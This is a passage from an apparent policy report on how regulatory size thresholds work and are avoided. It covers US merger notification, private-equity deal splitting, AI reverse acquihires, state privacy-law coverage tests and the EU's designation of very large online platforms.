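*Misaligned Measures of Control* (Asil, Barrios and Wollmann, 2023) explains two ways that splitting a purchase among funds run by the same firm can exempt a deal from notification. If the target is a partnership or a limited liability company, a buyer has to notify only when it gains control. If three of the firm's funds each buy a third of a $300 million partnership, none gains control, so none has to notify. If the target is a corporation of the same value, the size test can apply to each fund separately, and each would hold $100 million of shares, which is below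 the 2026 threshold. In both cases one firm manages the whole business after the deal, and it may already manage a competitor.

To see whether this happens in practice, the study compared reporting rates for private-equity deals and other deals of the same value. Below the threshold, nobody reports, as expected. Between about $100 million and $500 million, the reporting rate for private-equity deals was more than 25 percentage points lower than for other deals. A second way of identifying reportable deals gave similar results.

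Private-equity firms also use these structures to reduce taxes, share risk and divide fees, so the gap in reporting does not show that they set out to avoid antitrust review. But the gap affects a growing part of the economy, since private equity's share of the value of all deals rose from about 10 percent in 2001 to about 60 percent in 2021. The legal definition of control worked reasonably well when most buyers were corporations, but the same definition now misses more deals, a form of drift that indexing cannot correct.

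Some private-equity firms also build large companies from many small purchases. *Are Private Equity Funds Liable for Anticompetitive Acquisitions?* (Asil, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) notes that purchases of competitors historically escaped detection because each fell below the reporting thresholds. In one lawsuit, the FTC alleged that a private-equity firm and its anesthesia company consolidated three large Texas markets through 13 acquisitions, and that prices rose after each one.

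### Is the average unreported deal harmful?

None of these studies shows that raising the threshold did more harm than good. Stapp makes this objection to *Stealth Consolidation*, and Wollmann makes a similar point in the study itself. The higher threshold saved companies money and freed the agencies to pursue other cases, but Wollmann did not weigh those benefits against the harm. Companies might also make more small acquisitions because they are now cheaper and quicker, rather than to escape a justified challenge.

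Lower filing costs cannot easily explain why mergers between competitors rose so much more than other mergers, since both kinds avoided the same paperwork. The dialysis study also fills many of the gaps by using local markets instead of industry codes, measuring deaths and hospital stays, and comparing benefits with enforcement costs. The retail prices in the study by Kepler, Naiker and Stewart are stronger evidence than margins, because a more efficient company can earn a higher margin without raising prices.

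However, both pieces of evidence come from unrepresentative deals. Dialysis markets are unusually small and the patients unusually vulnerable. Chicago Booth noted in its account of the research that it is still unknown whether small mergers elsewhere do as much damage. Deals just below the threshold include those whose parties worked hardest to avoid review, so their effect on prices is weak evidence of what a typical $40 million acquisition does.

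Even in dialysis, the FTC stopped only about 300 of roughly 2,000 reportable clinic purchases. The average exempt purchase may well have been harmless. The $2.1 billion comes from a minority that the FTC would have stopped, or that companies would not have attempted, if the FTC had known about them. That minority matters more than the average for a notification rule, because a short filing is a small burden when a deal is harmless and can prevent a lot of harm when it is not. The strongest case is therefore for brief notices in industries with small local markets. The evidence for a much lower threshold across the whole economy is weaker.

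### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

Since 2024, large technology companies have obtained most of what makes an AI startup valuable by hiring its staff and licensing its technology instead of buying the company. In March 2024, nearly all of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, which made a chatbot called Pi, left for Microsoft. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for a license to its technology and $30 million for a promise not to sue. Inflection used the money to pay its investors, appointed new managers and turned to selling its technology to businesses. Neither company notified the government of the deal, according to *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* (Fridman 2026).

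Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire. In an ordinary acquihire, a company buys a startup mainly for its staff, and the usual notification rules apply. Other companies soon copied Microsoft's version. The table draws on Fridman, and for Groq, a maker of AI chips, on Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

| Large company and startup | Date | Reported payment | Who moved |
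|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all employees |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Not disclosed | Founders and nearly two-thirds of employees |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Founders and 30 employees |
| Amazon and Covariant | August 2024 | $380 million | Founders and about a quarter of employees |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Several key staff |
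| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion | Founder and several executives |

Every disclosed payment is far above the notification threshold, so the threshold's exact level makes no difference. The companies' position depends on what counts as an acquisition. The American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains that the Act applies only when a company buys voting securities or assets. In a typical reverse acquihire, the startup's shares do not change hands. The startup also keeps its technology, because the license is non-exclusive and it can still use the software or license it to others. The startup does not own its employees, who may resign at any time.

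Fridman argues that these deals are still acquisitions of assets, because an AI startup's most valuable asset is its know-how, meaning what its team has learned about building models, including which approaches failed. When the whole team moves, the know-how moves with it, and the startup may still own the code but have nobody who can develop it further. The FTC has traditionally concentrated on tangible assets, and courts have said little about whether know-how counts as an asset, so a company that assumed it doesn't could win or lose if challenged.

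If a deal is really an acquisition in disguise, the fee should roughly match the price of the whole company. Google paid $2.4 billion in the Windsurf deal, 80 percent of the $3 billion for which OpenAI had earlier tried to buy the company. According to 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Groq had a valuation of about $7 billion before Nvidia agreed to pay more than twice that. A non-exclusive license alone seems unlikely to be worth so much. The Inflection deal fits less well because the $650 million payment was only about a sixth of the startup's last valuation of more than $4 billion, though that valuation may have been out of date.

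Startups fare differently after these deals. After Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale AI and hired its chief executive in 2025, Scale cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Another company later bought what was left of Windsurf, but Groq still runs its cloud service. The case for treating a deal as a merger is weaker if the startup continues to compete.

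Any rule would also have to separate these deals from ordinary hiring. Engine, a group that represents startups, warns in *The FTC and DOJ Want to Rewrite Merger Filing Rules* that a broad definition could discourage engineers from changing jobs and small companies from licensing their technology. Fridman would look at the amount paid, the number of people who move, and whether the large company takes over the startup's former business. The first two are also size thresholds, and companies could stay below them by hiring in stages or paying employees directly instead of paying the startup.

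The FTC opened an investigation of the Microsoft and Inflection deal in 2024 but had published no findings as of May 2026. In a January 2026 interview reported by LexisNexis, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was starting to examine whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review. He blamed the previous administration's aggressive enforcement for encouraging them. Engine similarly argues that startups look for other ways to sell when ordinary acquisitions become slow and uncertain. That may explain why such deals spread when they did, but buyers were already pricing deals below the threshold two decades earlier, under administrations of both parties.

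The warnings became more specific in March. An FTC official said that failing to file for reverse acqui-hires could violate the Act (Kowarski, 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). A week later, the FTC's top antitrust official said these deals appeared to be designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

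Between those two statements, the FTC and the Justice Department jointly issued a *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). The agencies said that unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor had increased, including some that leave the startup intact but unable to compete. They said they were considering new rules for reverse acquihires and for some non-exclusive licenses. According to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update Status Quo While Agencies Consider New Premerger Rules*, the agencies aim to publish any proposal by the end of 2026, so new rules could take effect in 2027.

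The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review. Reuters, citing the *New York Times*, reported in September 2026 that the inquiry began shortly after the companies announced the deal and that the department had sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia defended the deal as good for innovation and consumers. The inquiry may depend on an FTC rule against transactions designed to avoid notification, which the agencies have enforced only sporadically, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026). The department could seek fines but probably will not try to undo the deal, and it may conclude that Nvidia did nothing wrong. The investigation does not seem to have deterred Nvidia, which in August 2026 was planning to pay $6 billion to license models from another startup, Poolside, and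 to hire more than 100 of its employees.

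## How have the size tests in US state privacy laws held up?

California's revenue threshold is worth about 20 percent less in real terms than when the law passed in 2018, because inflation adjustments began late and never made up for the delay. State privacy laws also set thresholds based on the number of residents whose data a company handles. Inflation does not erode these thresholds, but states have changed them. California voters doubled their state's number, and Connecticut and Montana recently cut theirs.

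### California's three tests

The CCPA gives California residents rights over the personal information that companies hold about them, including the right to see it, delete it and stop its sale. A for-profit company that does business in the state must comply if it meets any one of three tests, which Jackson Lewis' *Navigating the California Consumer Privacy Act* sets out:

- **Revenue.** The company had more than $26.625 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.
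- **Consumer count.** It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. "Sharing" means passing data to another company for advertising that follows people across websites, even if nobody pays for the data.
- **Data sales.** At least half of its revenue comes from selling or sharing personal information.

A hypothetical shoe retailer in Nevada has $22 million in revenue and 60,000 customers in California. Another 90,000 Californians visit its website without buying anything, and the website sends browsing data on all 150,000 to an advertising network. The retailer is below the revenue threshold and makes its money from shoes, not data, but it must comply with California's law because it shares the data of more than 100,000 Californians.

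The retailer could escape the law by removing the advertising tracker. The retailer would still hold the names, addresses and purchases of 60,000 people, but California's count leaves out data that a company collects only for its own use. If its revenue then grew to $27 million, the law would apply again, whatever the retailer did with the data.

The revenue test can reach companies that handle very little data. A steel fabricator with $40 million in sales and a few hundred business contacts in California must comply, because the CCPA has no general exception for business contacts. The consumer count is closer to the law's purpose. Gaming it is also less worrying, because a company that stops sharing data to get under 100,000 consumers has done part of what the law was meant to achieve, while turning away sales to stay under the revenue threshold does not protect privacy.

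### Whose revenue counts

California's revenue test counts revenue from anywhere in the world. The state's attorney general confirmed this in response to questions about the regulations, as the law firm Jackson Lewis notes. A company with $30 million in worldwide sales therefore meets the test even if only $100,000 comes from California, while a company with $20 million in sales, all from California, does not.

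This makes sense if the threshold is meant to spare companies that cannot afford the fixed costs of compliance, since what a company can afford depends on its total revenue. It also keeps companies from getting under the threshold by booking their sales in another state.

Splitting the company is a more promising way around the test. When a company meets one of the tests, the CCPA also covers any company that controls it or that it controls, but only if the two share a brand and the first gives the second consumers' personal information. Control includes owning more than half of the voting shares or having a controlling influence over management.

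Suppose a retailer with $40 million in revenue moves its shoe and clothing businesses into separate companies with $20 million each. If neither company meets a test on its own, the affiliate rule covers neither, because it does not add their revenues together. But another section of the CCPA requires courts to disregard the intermediate steps of a transaction designed to avoid the law, so a split with no other purpose would be risky.

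A company could also shift its revenue between years. The test uses only the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company heading for $27 million could delay $500,000 of December sales until January and finish at $26.5 million. It would then start the new year with an extra $500,000 and would have to delay even more the following December. Averaging revenue over several years would make this less useful. With a five-year average, the same delay would lower the measured figure by only $100,000.

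### An index that started late

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 375* (2018), which the governor approved on June 28, 2018, created the CCPA and set its revenue threshold at $25 million. The threshold did not change for more than six years.

The law already called for an adjustment in January of every odd-numbered year, but each adjustment required a new regulation, and it was unclear who had to write it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 3286* (2024) described this as the job of the California Privacy Protection Agency, with help from the attorney general's staff. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3286* (2024), an analysis of the same bill, said it was the attorney general's. January 2021 and January 2023 passed without an adjustment, perhaps partly because of this confusion.

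In late 2023, the California Privacy Protection Agency drafted an increase that would have raised the threshold to $27.98 million, according to WilmerHale's *CPPA Publishes Additional Proposed Regulations* (2023). The increase matches the rise in California's average prices between 2020 and 2022, so even the draft left out the first two years of inflation.

The legislature then replaced the rulemaking with a formula. Under the current text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.199.95*, the agency takes the percentage change in the California CPI from August to August over the previous two years and applies it to the threshold. It posts the result on its website by January 15, without a rulemaking. For January 2025, the relevant months were August 2022 and August 2024. The index stood at 322.275 and 343.108, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer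 Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026), so the calculation is:

343.108 ÷ 322.275 = 1.0646, an increase of about 6.5 percent

$25 million × 1.065 = $26.625 million

Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024) reports that the agency announced this figure in December 2024. The agency appears to have rounded the percentage before multiplying, which added about $9,000 to the threshold.

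The formula left out all inflation before August 2022. Prices rose 18.3 percent between June 2018 and August 2022, nearly three times as much as in the two years the formula counted. The table compares the actual threshold with two alternatives.

| Method | Threshold in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Inflation since August 2022 only (actual) | $26.6 million |
| The 2023 draft figure, plus the same 6.5 percent | $29.8 million |
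| All inflation since June 2018 | $31.5 million |

Companies with between $26.6 million and $31.5 million in revenue in 2024 therefore met the test only because the adjustments began late. Nobody seems to have contested the late start. The bill passed the Assembly 71 to 0, and neither committee received any letters of support or opposition. The committees' analyses presented the formula as a way to streamline the agency's work and did not discuss how much inflation it would leave out.

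The gap is permanent because each adjustment starts from the last figure and adds only the latest two years of inflation. The merger threshold has a similar flaw, since its formula skips GNP growth between 2001 and 2003. California's error is larger relative to the number of years skipped, because those years included a period of high inflation.

California's threshold was still about $26.6 million in August 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The next adjustment takes effect in January 2027. California prices rose 6.4 percent between August 2024 and June 2026, so the new threshold will probably be about $28.3 million. If the threshold had kept pace with prices since it was first set, it would have reached $33.5 million by June 2026.

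A company with $27.5 million in revenue in 2026 would probably fall outside the revenue test under the new figure. But the agency may post the figure as late as two weeks after it takes effect, so the company could begin the year unsure whether the test applies.

The formula also depends on data from a single month, August. The federal government shutdown left California without an index for October 2025. If a future shutdown left it without one for August, the agency would have no number to use, because the clause does not provide a substitute.

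The same adjustment applies to penalties, and in January 2025 it raised the maximum fine for an ordinary violation from $2,500 to $2,663. The formula allows only increases, so the threshold and fines would not fall if prices did.

### How California changed its consumer count

The original threshold was 50,000 consumers, households or devices, including those whose data a company received for its own commercial purposes. A website receiving data from 137 new devices a day would reach 50,000 within a year. One person with a phone, a tablet and a laptop could count three times.

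In November 2020, California voters approved Proposition 24, which amended the CCPA. It raised the threshold in the consumer test to 100,000, stopped counting devices, and limited the test to data that a company buys, sells or shares. Although the measure's stated purpose was to strengthen privacy, these changes exempted some smaller companies. The changes generally took effect in January 2023.

The threshold of 100,000 people is not indexed, and inflation is no reason to index it, because a count of people doesn't depend on prices. But more shops will pass the threshold as they move online and add advertising trackers to their websites, even if the state's population stays the same, and a price index would not correct for that.

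Raising the count again could be difficult. Under Proposition 24, the legislature can amend the law by majority vote only if the change furthers the measure's purpose of protecting privacy. That makes the count easier to lower than to raise, because raising it would release companies from the law. Supporters of an increase would have to argue that it protects privacy in some other way, perhaps by letting the agency concentrate on companies that do more harm.

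### What other states chose

Many states have passed privacy laws since California, and they measure size in different ways. The table applies several of their size tests to an invented software company with $30 million in revenue and personal data on 120,000 residents of each state. The company doesn't sell data or hold sensitive data. Connecticut's test is the one in force since July 2026, and California's figure is for 2026. The others are as the states passed them.

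| State | Main test | Must the company comply? |
|---|---|---|
| California | More than $26.625 million in revenue, or 100,000 consumers or households whose data it buys, sells or shares, or half of revenue from data | Yes |
| Virginia | 100,000 residents, or 25,000 if more than half of revenue comes from selling data | Yes |
| Connecticut | 35,000 residents, or any sensitive data, or any data offered for sale | Yes |
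| Utah | At least $25 million in revenue and 100,000 residents | Yes |
| Tennessee | More than $25 million in revenue and 175,000 residents | No |
| Texas and Nebraska | Not a small business under federal standards | No |
| Florida | More than $1 billion in worldwide revenue, plus a listed line of business | No |

Utah and Tennessee also lower the threshold to 25,000 residents for companies that earn more than half of their revenue from selling data, but those companies must still meet the revenue test.

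Whether a law joins its thresholds with "or" or "and" matters as much as the numbers. California's law covers a company that meets any one of three thresholds, while Utah's and Tennessee's laws exempt any company below the revenue threshold. Utah's law therefore does not apply to a free app with $1 million in revenue, even if it has data on 1.5 million people in Utah, nearly half the state's population. Virginia's law would apply to a similar app in Virginia, because Virginia has no revenue test.

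Utah and Tennessee adopted California's original $25 million revenue threshold but not the clause that adjusts it for inflation. Inflation will therefore gradually bring in companies that are smaller in real terms, though only those that also meet the laws' threshold for number of consumers.

Texas and Nebraska use the US Small Business Administration's size limits, which are set for each industry by number of employees or average annual receipts. When the Texas law took effect in 2024, the limit for software publishers was $47 million in receipts. The federal rules average receipts over five years and include those of affiliates, so delaying sales or splitting a company does much less to keep it under the limit than in California.

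The federal agency also reviews its limits for inflation at least every five years, so Texas doesn't have to. But it sets them mainly to decide which companies qualify for federal loans and contracts, and a company can be small by those limits while holding data on millions of people. Texas partly addresses this by forbidding even small businesses to sell sensitive data without consent.

Florida's main privacy duties apply to a handful of very large companies. Besides having more than $1 billion in revenue, a company must get at least half of its revenue from online advertising, operate a voice-controlled smart speaker service, or run an app store with at least 250,000 apps. Inflation hardly matters to this test, since the largest technology companies are far above $1 billion and most other companies that large do none of the listed things. Coverage depends mostly on the listed lines of business,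 which could become outdated if the same companies move into new products.

### Counts as a share of population

The same count can be strict in one state and lenient in another. The next table uses populations from the 2020 census. The last column shows how many US customers a company would need to reach each state's count, if its customers were spread evenly across the country.

| State | Count | Share of population | US customers |
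|---|---|---|---|
| California | 100,000 | 0.25% | 0.8 million |
| Maryland | 35,000 | 0.57% | 1.9 million |
| Connecticut since July 2026 | 35,000 | 0.97% | 3.2 million |
| Virginia | 100,000 | 1.2% | 3.8 million |
| Montana since October 2025 | 25,000 | 2.3% | 7.6 million |
| Tennessee | 175,000 | 2.5% | 8.4 million |
| New Hampshire | 35,000 | 2.5% | 8.4 million |
| Connecticut before the cut | 100,000 | 2.8% | 9.2 million |
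| Utah | 100,000 | 3.1% | 10.1 million |
| Rhode Island | 35,000 | 3.2% | 10.6 million |
| Delaware | 35,000 | 3.5% | 11.7 million |
| Montana before the cut | 50,000 | 4.6% | 15.3 million |

As a share of state population, California's threshold is the lowest, but it also counts the narrowest group of people, because most other states include people whose data a company merely holds. Delaware's threshold of 35,000 people is lower than Virginia's 100,000, but it is three times as large a share of the state's population.

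Montana cut its threshold from 50,000 consumers to 25,000, and from 25,000 to 15,000 for companies that get more than a quarter of their revenue from selling data. Cooley's *The Evolving State Privacy Landscape* (2025) notes that 25,000 is the lowest such threshold in any state, but less unusual given Montana's small population. A national retailer that reaches the new threshold probably has to comply in several larger states already. The cut matters more to local companies, such as a Montana grocery chain with 30,000 people in its loyalty program.

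Connecticut's new threshold of 35,000 consumers matches those of Delaware, New Hampshire, Maryland and Rhode Island, according to American Legal Blogger's *Connecticut the Provisions State Adds New Provisions to Its Privacy Law* (2025). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) also added two triggers with no minimum size. Since July 1, 2026, the law has applied to companies that handle any sensitive data about consumers, except data used only to complete a payment, and to companies that offer any personal data for sale.

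The broad definition of sensitive data includes precise location, information that reveals a health condition, and bank or card numbers combined with the codes needed to use them. A yoga studio in Hartford that keeps notes on 300 clients' injuries would have to comply, although it has less than 1 percent of the clients needed to meet the count threshold. Its staff records would not trigger the law, because Connecticut's definition of a consumer excludes employees.

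For businesses like this, Connecticut has replaced a size test with a test of what the company does. A company can't avoid the new triggers by reducing its numbers, and inflation and population growth don't affect them. But the triggers bring back the problem size thresholds were supposed to solve, because the studio faces many of the same fixed costs as a national chain.

Both states also narrowed their exemptions for financial companies. Each had exempted every institution subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law. They now exempt data protected by that law, along with banks, credit unions and some other companies. A nonbank lender may therefore have to comply for its other data, such as records of who visited its website. Changing an exemption can affect coverage as much as changing a size threshold.

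### Why avoidance is hard to measure

Companies have a reason to stay just below California's revenue threshold, unless they already meet the consumer count and must comply whatever their revenue. To test for bunching, a researcher would need the revenues of many companies near the threshold, but the CCPA doesn't require companies to report their size, as bank regulation does. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies and tells nobody if it decides that it doesn't, so outsiders can't distinguish companies that are exempt from those that wrongly think they are.

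Most American companies with revenues around $25 million are private and do not publish their accounts. Tax authorities know their revenues but keep them confidential. Commercial databases offer estimates, but these are often rounded, so a spike in the number of companies at $25 million could come from the rounding.

The consumer count is even harder to observe. Anyone can inspect a website and see whether it sends data to advertisers, but they can't see how many of its visitors live in California. The company may not know either, because visitors who never log in leave only an approximate location and the same person may appear several times on different devices. Proposition 24 dropped devices from the count, which made the measure fairer but removed the part that was easiest to check.

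A company could also deliberately keep a careless count of its visitors. To prove that it shared data on 105,000 Californians and not 95,000, a regulator would need the company's internal records, which regulators normally see only after opening an investigation for some other reason.

California's new cybersecurity audit requirement may provide more information about companies' sizes. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, companies that must have an audit will certify it by April 2028 if they make over $100 million, by April 2029 if they make $50 million to $100 million, and by April 2030 if they make less. The date of a company's first certification will therefore roughly indicate its size. But many of the companies closest to the $26.6 million threshold will never have to certify an audit, because the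 requirement depends partly on how much data a company handles.

The late start to indexing makes it easier to test whether companies stay below the threshold to avoid the law. Until 2025 the threshold was a fixed round number, so avoidance would have been hard to distinguish from rounding. It has since moved to $26.625 million and will probably move again in January 2027. A researcher with access to tax records could check whether an excess of companies just below the threshold moved with it, as an excess of mergers does each year with the notification threshold.

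## How does the EU decide which online platforms are very large?

Under the DSA, an online platform or search engine is "very large" once it has at least 45 million users in the EU in an average month and the European Commission has designated it. The threshold, about a tenth of the EU's population, has not changed since 2022. A platform's user count is much less certain. In the best-documented dispute, the fashion retailer Zalando said about 30 million of its users counted toward the threshold, while the Commission said more than 83 million did.

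### The rule

National authorities supervise most platforms, but the Commission supervises very large ones, which have extra duties. They must assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections, public health and children. They must also pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data, publish a database of their advertisements and pay a yearly fee for their supervision. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

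According to the preamble to the DSA, a service that reaches a significant share of the EU's population can do disproportionate harm. Lawmakers set that share at 10 percent. The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so the threshold is 45 million users after rounding.

Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article on designation. Together with the reporting rules, it creates this procedure:

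1. Every six months, each platform and search engine publishes its average monthly users in the EU over the past six months.
2. The Commission or the national authority can demand an up-to-date figure at any time, with an explanation of how the company reached it.
3. The Commission designates any service at or above 45 million. It can use the company's figure or "any other information available", but a company has 10 working days to respond if the Commission goes beyond the published figure. A company can't escape designation by failing to report.
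4. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company.
5. The Commission ends a designation only after the service has stayed below 45 million for an uninterrupted year.

Suppose a platform has 41, 43, 44, 46, 48 and 51 million users in six successive months. The average is 45.5 million, so the platform qualifies even though it was below the threshold for half of the period. If its average then moved back and forth between 44 and 46 million, it would remain designated, because it would never complete a full year below the threshold.

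The Commission must change the user threshold if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5 percent from its 2020 level, or from its level at the last adjustment. The new threshold is 10 percent of the current population, rounded to the nearest million. A 5 percent change is about 22 million people, so a rise of that size would move the threshold to roughly 47 million and a fall would move it to roughly 42 million. The population had barely changed by 2025, when it was about 450 million, so births and migration are unlikely to trigger an adjustment soon, but the entry of a large country such as Ukraine could.

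An EU-wide threshold can exclude services that dominate a single country. A social network used by half of all Germans would have about 42 million users and fall just short, while one used by a tenth of the people in every member state would qualify.

### Who counts as a user

The DSA calls users "active recipients". On a platform, these are people who see or hear its content or supply content themselves. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) provides most of the details, but it is staff guidance and does not bind the Commission or the courts.

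A person doesn't need an account to count as an active recipient. Someone who scrolls through search results on a shopping site without logging in or buying anything counts, and so do the traders who list products there and the companies that advertise. People who see a platform's content only because another service links to it or indexes it do not count.

Each person should count only once, whether they use a phone, a laptop or both, but the rule applies only "where possible". As with California's consumer count, anonymous visitors who use several devices are hard to recognize as one person, and according to the guidance, the duty to count users neither requires nor permits tracking them. Companies may, but don't have to, leave out bots, the automated programs that visit websites, if they can identify the bots without processing more personal data.

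These choices can easily determine whether a service is above the threshold. A discussion forum might record visits from 60 million different browsers and apps in a month. If 10 percent of them are bots, removing those leaves 54 million. If the average person uses 1.25 devices, that represents about 43 million people. A forum that could correct only for multiple devices would report 48 million, and one that could make neither correction would report 60 million. Of these four figures for the same audience, only the lowest is below the threshold.

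The guidance says the figure should reflect everyone who used the service at least once in the previous six months, which is hard to reconcile with a monthly average. Suppose a ticket site has 60 million visitors in six months, each of whom comes in only one of those months. It has 10 million users in an average month, but 60 million if everyone who visited during the six months is counted. The regulation requires a monthly average, so 10 million is the better answer.

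The test is narrower for search engines. A person counts only after submitting a query and seeing results, and the owners of the websites in those results do not count.

### Zalando

Many online shops sell their own goods alongside goods from other sellers. The DSA treats such a shop as an online platform only for the other sellers' goods, because only those listings display information that somebody else supplied. It is therefore unclear whether a customer who came to buy the shop's own products should count as a user of the platform.

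Zalando runs a shop of this kind, selling clothes and beauty products itself and letting outside sellers use its site through its Partner Programme. When the Commission designated it in April 2023, it counted all of the site's monthly users, more than 83 million. Zalando sued, arguing that only about 30 million of them should count. It based that figure on the value of partners' sales, which suggests that partners made roughly 36 percent of all sales by value.

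Sales are a poor guide to how many visitors have seen a partner's product. Suppose 36 percent of the products on the site come from partners and visitors pick products to look at randomly. If each visitor looks at one product a month, about 30 million of the 83 million will see a partner's product. If each looks at two, the chance of seeing at least one from a partner is 1 − 0.64², or 59 percent, so about 49 million people will see one, which is above the threshold. If each looks at five, about 74 million will. Real visitors don't choose randomly, and some may look only at Zalando's own goods. But an estimate of 30 million is about right only if most people look at a single product or keep to one kind of seller.

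The EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, ruled against Zalando in September 2025, as summarized in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). The court agreed that Zalando's own sales do not make it an online platform and that the count should cover people exposed to partners' information. But Zalando could not tell which of its users those were. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, the site had one product page for it, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The court therefore held that the Commission was entitled to treat all of Zalando's users as exposed.

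The ruling puts the burden of separating users on the company. According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the provider has to choose a reliable method that does not underestimate its users. Zalando could count only those who had seen partners' information if it had a reliable way to do so. A mixed service that keeps poor records therefore gets the higher count under the DSA. California's privacy law creates the opposite incentive, because a company may benefit from not knowing how many Californians visit its website.

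However, the default works only when somebody knows the total. Zalando had a figure for all its visitors and was arguing about which of them to leave out. If a company has no reliable total, the Commission can use only outside estimates.

Under this reasoning, Zalando could also lower its count by moving partners' products to a separate part of the site and counting only the people who go there. Customers would find the shop less convenient and partners would probably sell less, so this would hurt its business more than a change in bookkeeping would.

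Zalando also argued that the DSA was too vague because the Commission had never adopted a binding method for counting users, although the DSA allows it to. A related law, the Digital Markets Act, explains in more detail how to count users. The court replied that flexibility does not make a rule uncertain, and that if other companies were counting badly, that was their fault and not the DSA's.

Zalando argued that the number of users does not show whether a platform is dangerous. The court answered that a marketplace with 45 million users can expose a large part of the population to dangerous or illegal products. That is true, but the number of users shows only how far harm could spread, not how likely it is. The court had to decide only whether the test was "manifestly inappropriate", a finding that lawmakers can easily avoid.

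Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The case was still pending in October 2026, according to Peers.

Amazon argued that the rule for designating platforms violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and the protection of confidential information, so its challenge had much less to do with counting users. The General Court rejected the case in November 2025, as Eunews (2025) reported. Amazon has also appealed, and the Commission has filed its own appeal in the same case. If Amazon won on fundamental rights grounds, the threshold might no longer apply to marketplaces, however many people used them.

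### Why the Commission didn't use companies' figures for its fees

The Commission has found the published counts hard to compare. It charges very large services a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them, which came to €42.6 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Each service's share depends partly on its number of users, so if one company undercounts, the others pay more.

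For the 2023 fees, the Commission used estimates from two data firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, instead of the companies' own figures. It explained that it could not compare the companies' figures reliably in the time it had, because they had used different methods and sources, with different degrees of precision, and some had claimed confidentiality. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court, and TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the counts that companies report for designation.

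The General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025) found that the Commission had good reason to use one method for every company, and that "active recipients" must mean the same thing for fees as for designation. But the Commission should have adopted its method as a general rule instead of putting it in an annex to each company's fee decision. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting such a rule, and the European Parliament and the Council can object to it. The court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok but left them in effect for the time being, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025).

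An estimate of user numbers can be accurate enough for setting fees but not for designation. The court noted that fees depend only on how a service's count compares with the others. Suppose three services have 100, 50 and 50 million users, and an outside firm misses a fifth of each service's users. Its estimates are 80, 40 and 40 million, so the services still pay half, a quarter and a quarter of the total. But if the Commission used the same estimates for designation, it would wrongly leave out the two smaller services, because 40 million is below the 45 million threshold.

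The court did not decide whether the outside figures were fair (Tar and Newman, 2025, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*). The European Audiovisual Observatory suggested that the Commission could fix the legal problem by adding a counting method to its existing fee regulation. By March 2026, Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the adult site Stripchat had brought new cases over their fees, partly about how the Commission measures users (MLex, 2026, *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee*).

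### Services below the threshold

A platform that turned away real users to stay below 45 million would lose advertising or sales. Choosing a favorable counting method costs much less and is hard for outsiders to detect.

Many services don't publish their actual number of users. The photo site Pexels says only that its average for January to June 2026 was "below 45 million". Nothing suggests that this is wrong, but a reader can't tell whether the site has 5 million users in the EU or 44 million. The staff guidance includes the question of whether companies must publish the actual number, but answers only that they must publish "information" on it.

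The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users in February 2024. Six months later, when its next figure was due, it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. That may have been accurate, since only some of Telegram's functions, such as public channels, make it an online platform. But without a number, it was impossible to tell whether Telegram was still approaching the threshold.

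The Commission does not have to accept the user count a company reports. The adult site Pornhub reported 33 million users in 2023, and the Commission designated it as a very large platform that December anyway. Pornhub's owner is challenging the decision in court.

Stripchat is the only service known to have lost its designation. The Commission designated it in 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025. Its operator, Technius, continued its lawsuit anyway, arguing that new user data showed Stripchat should never have been in the top category (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The free-speech group ARTICLE 19 joined the case on the Commission's side and argues in *EU Court of Justice* that the Commission must thoroughly investigate any attempt to avoid designation.

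On October 14, 2026, the General Court rejected Technius's challenge, though it accepted that the company still had a legal interest in the case after losing its designation (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión*, 2026). Outsiders still can't tell whether Stripchat's audience shrank or the company found a way to count it that gave a lower number.

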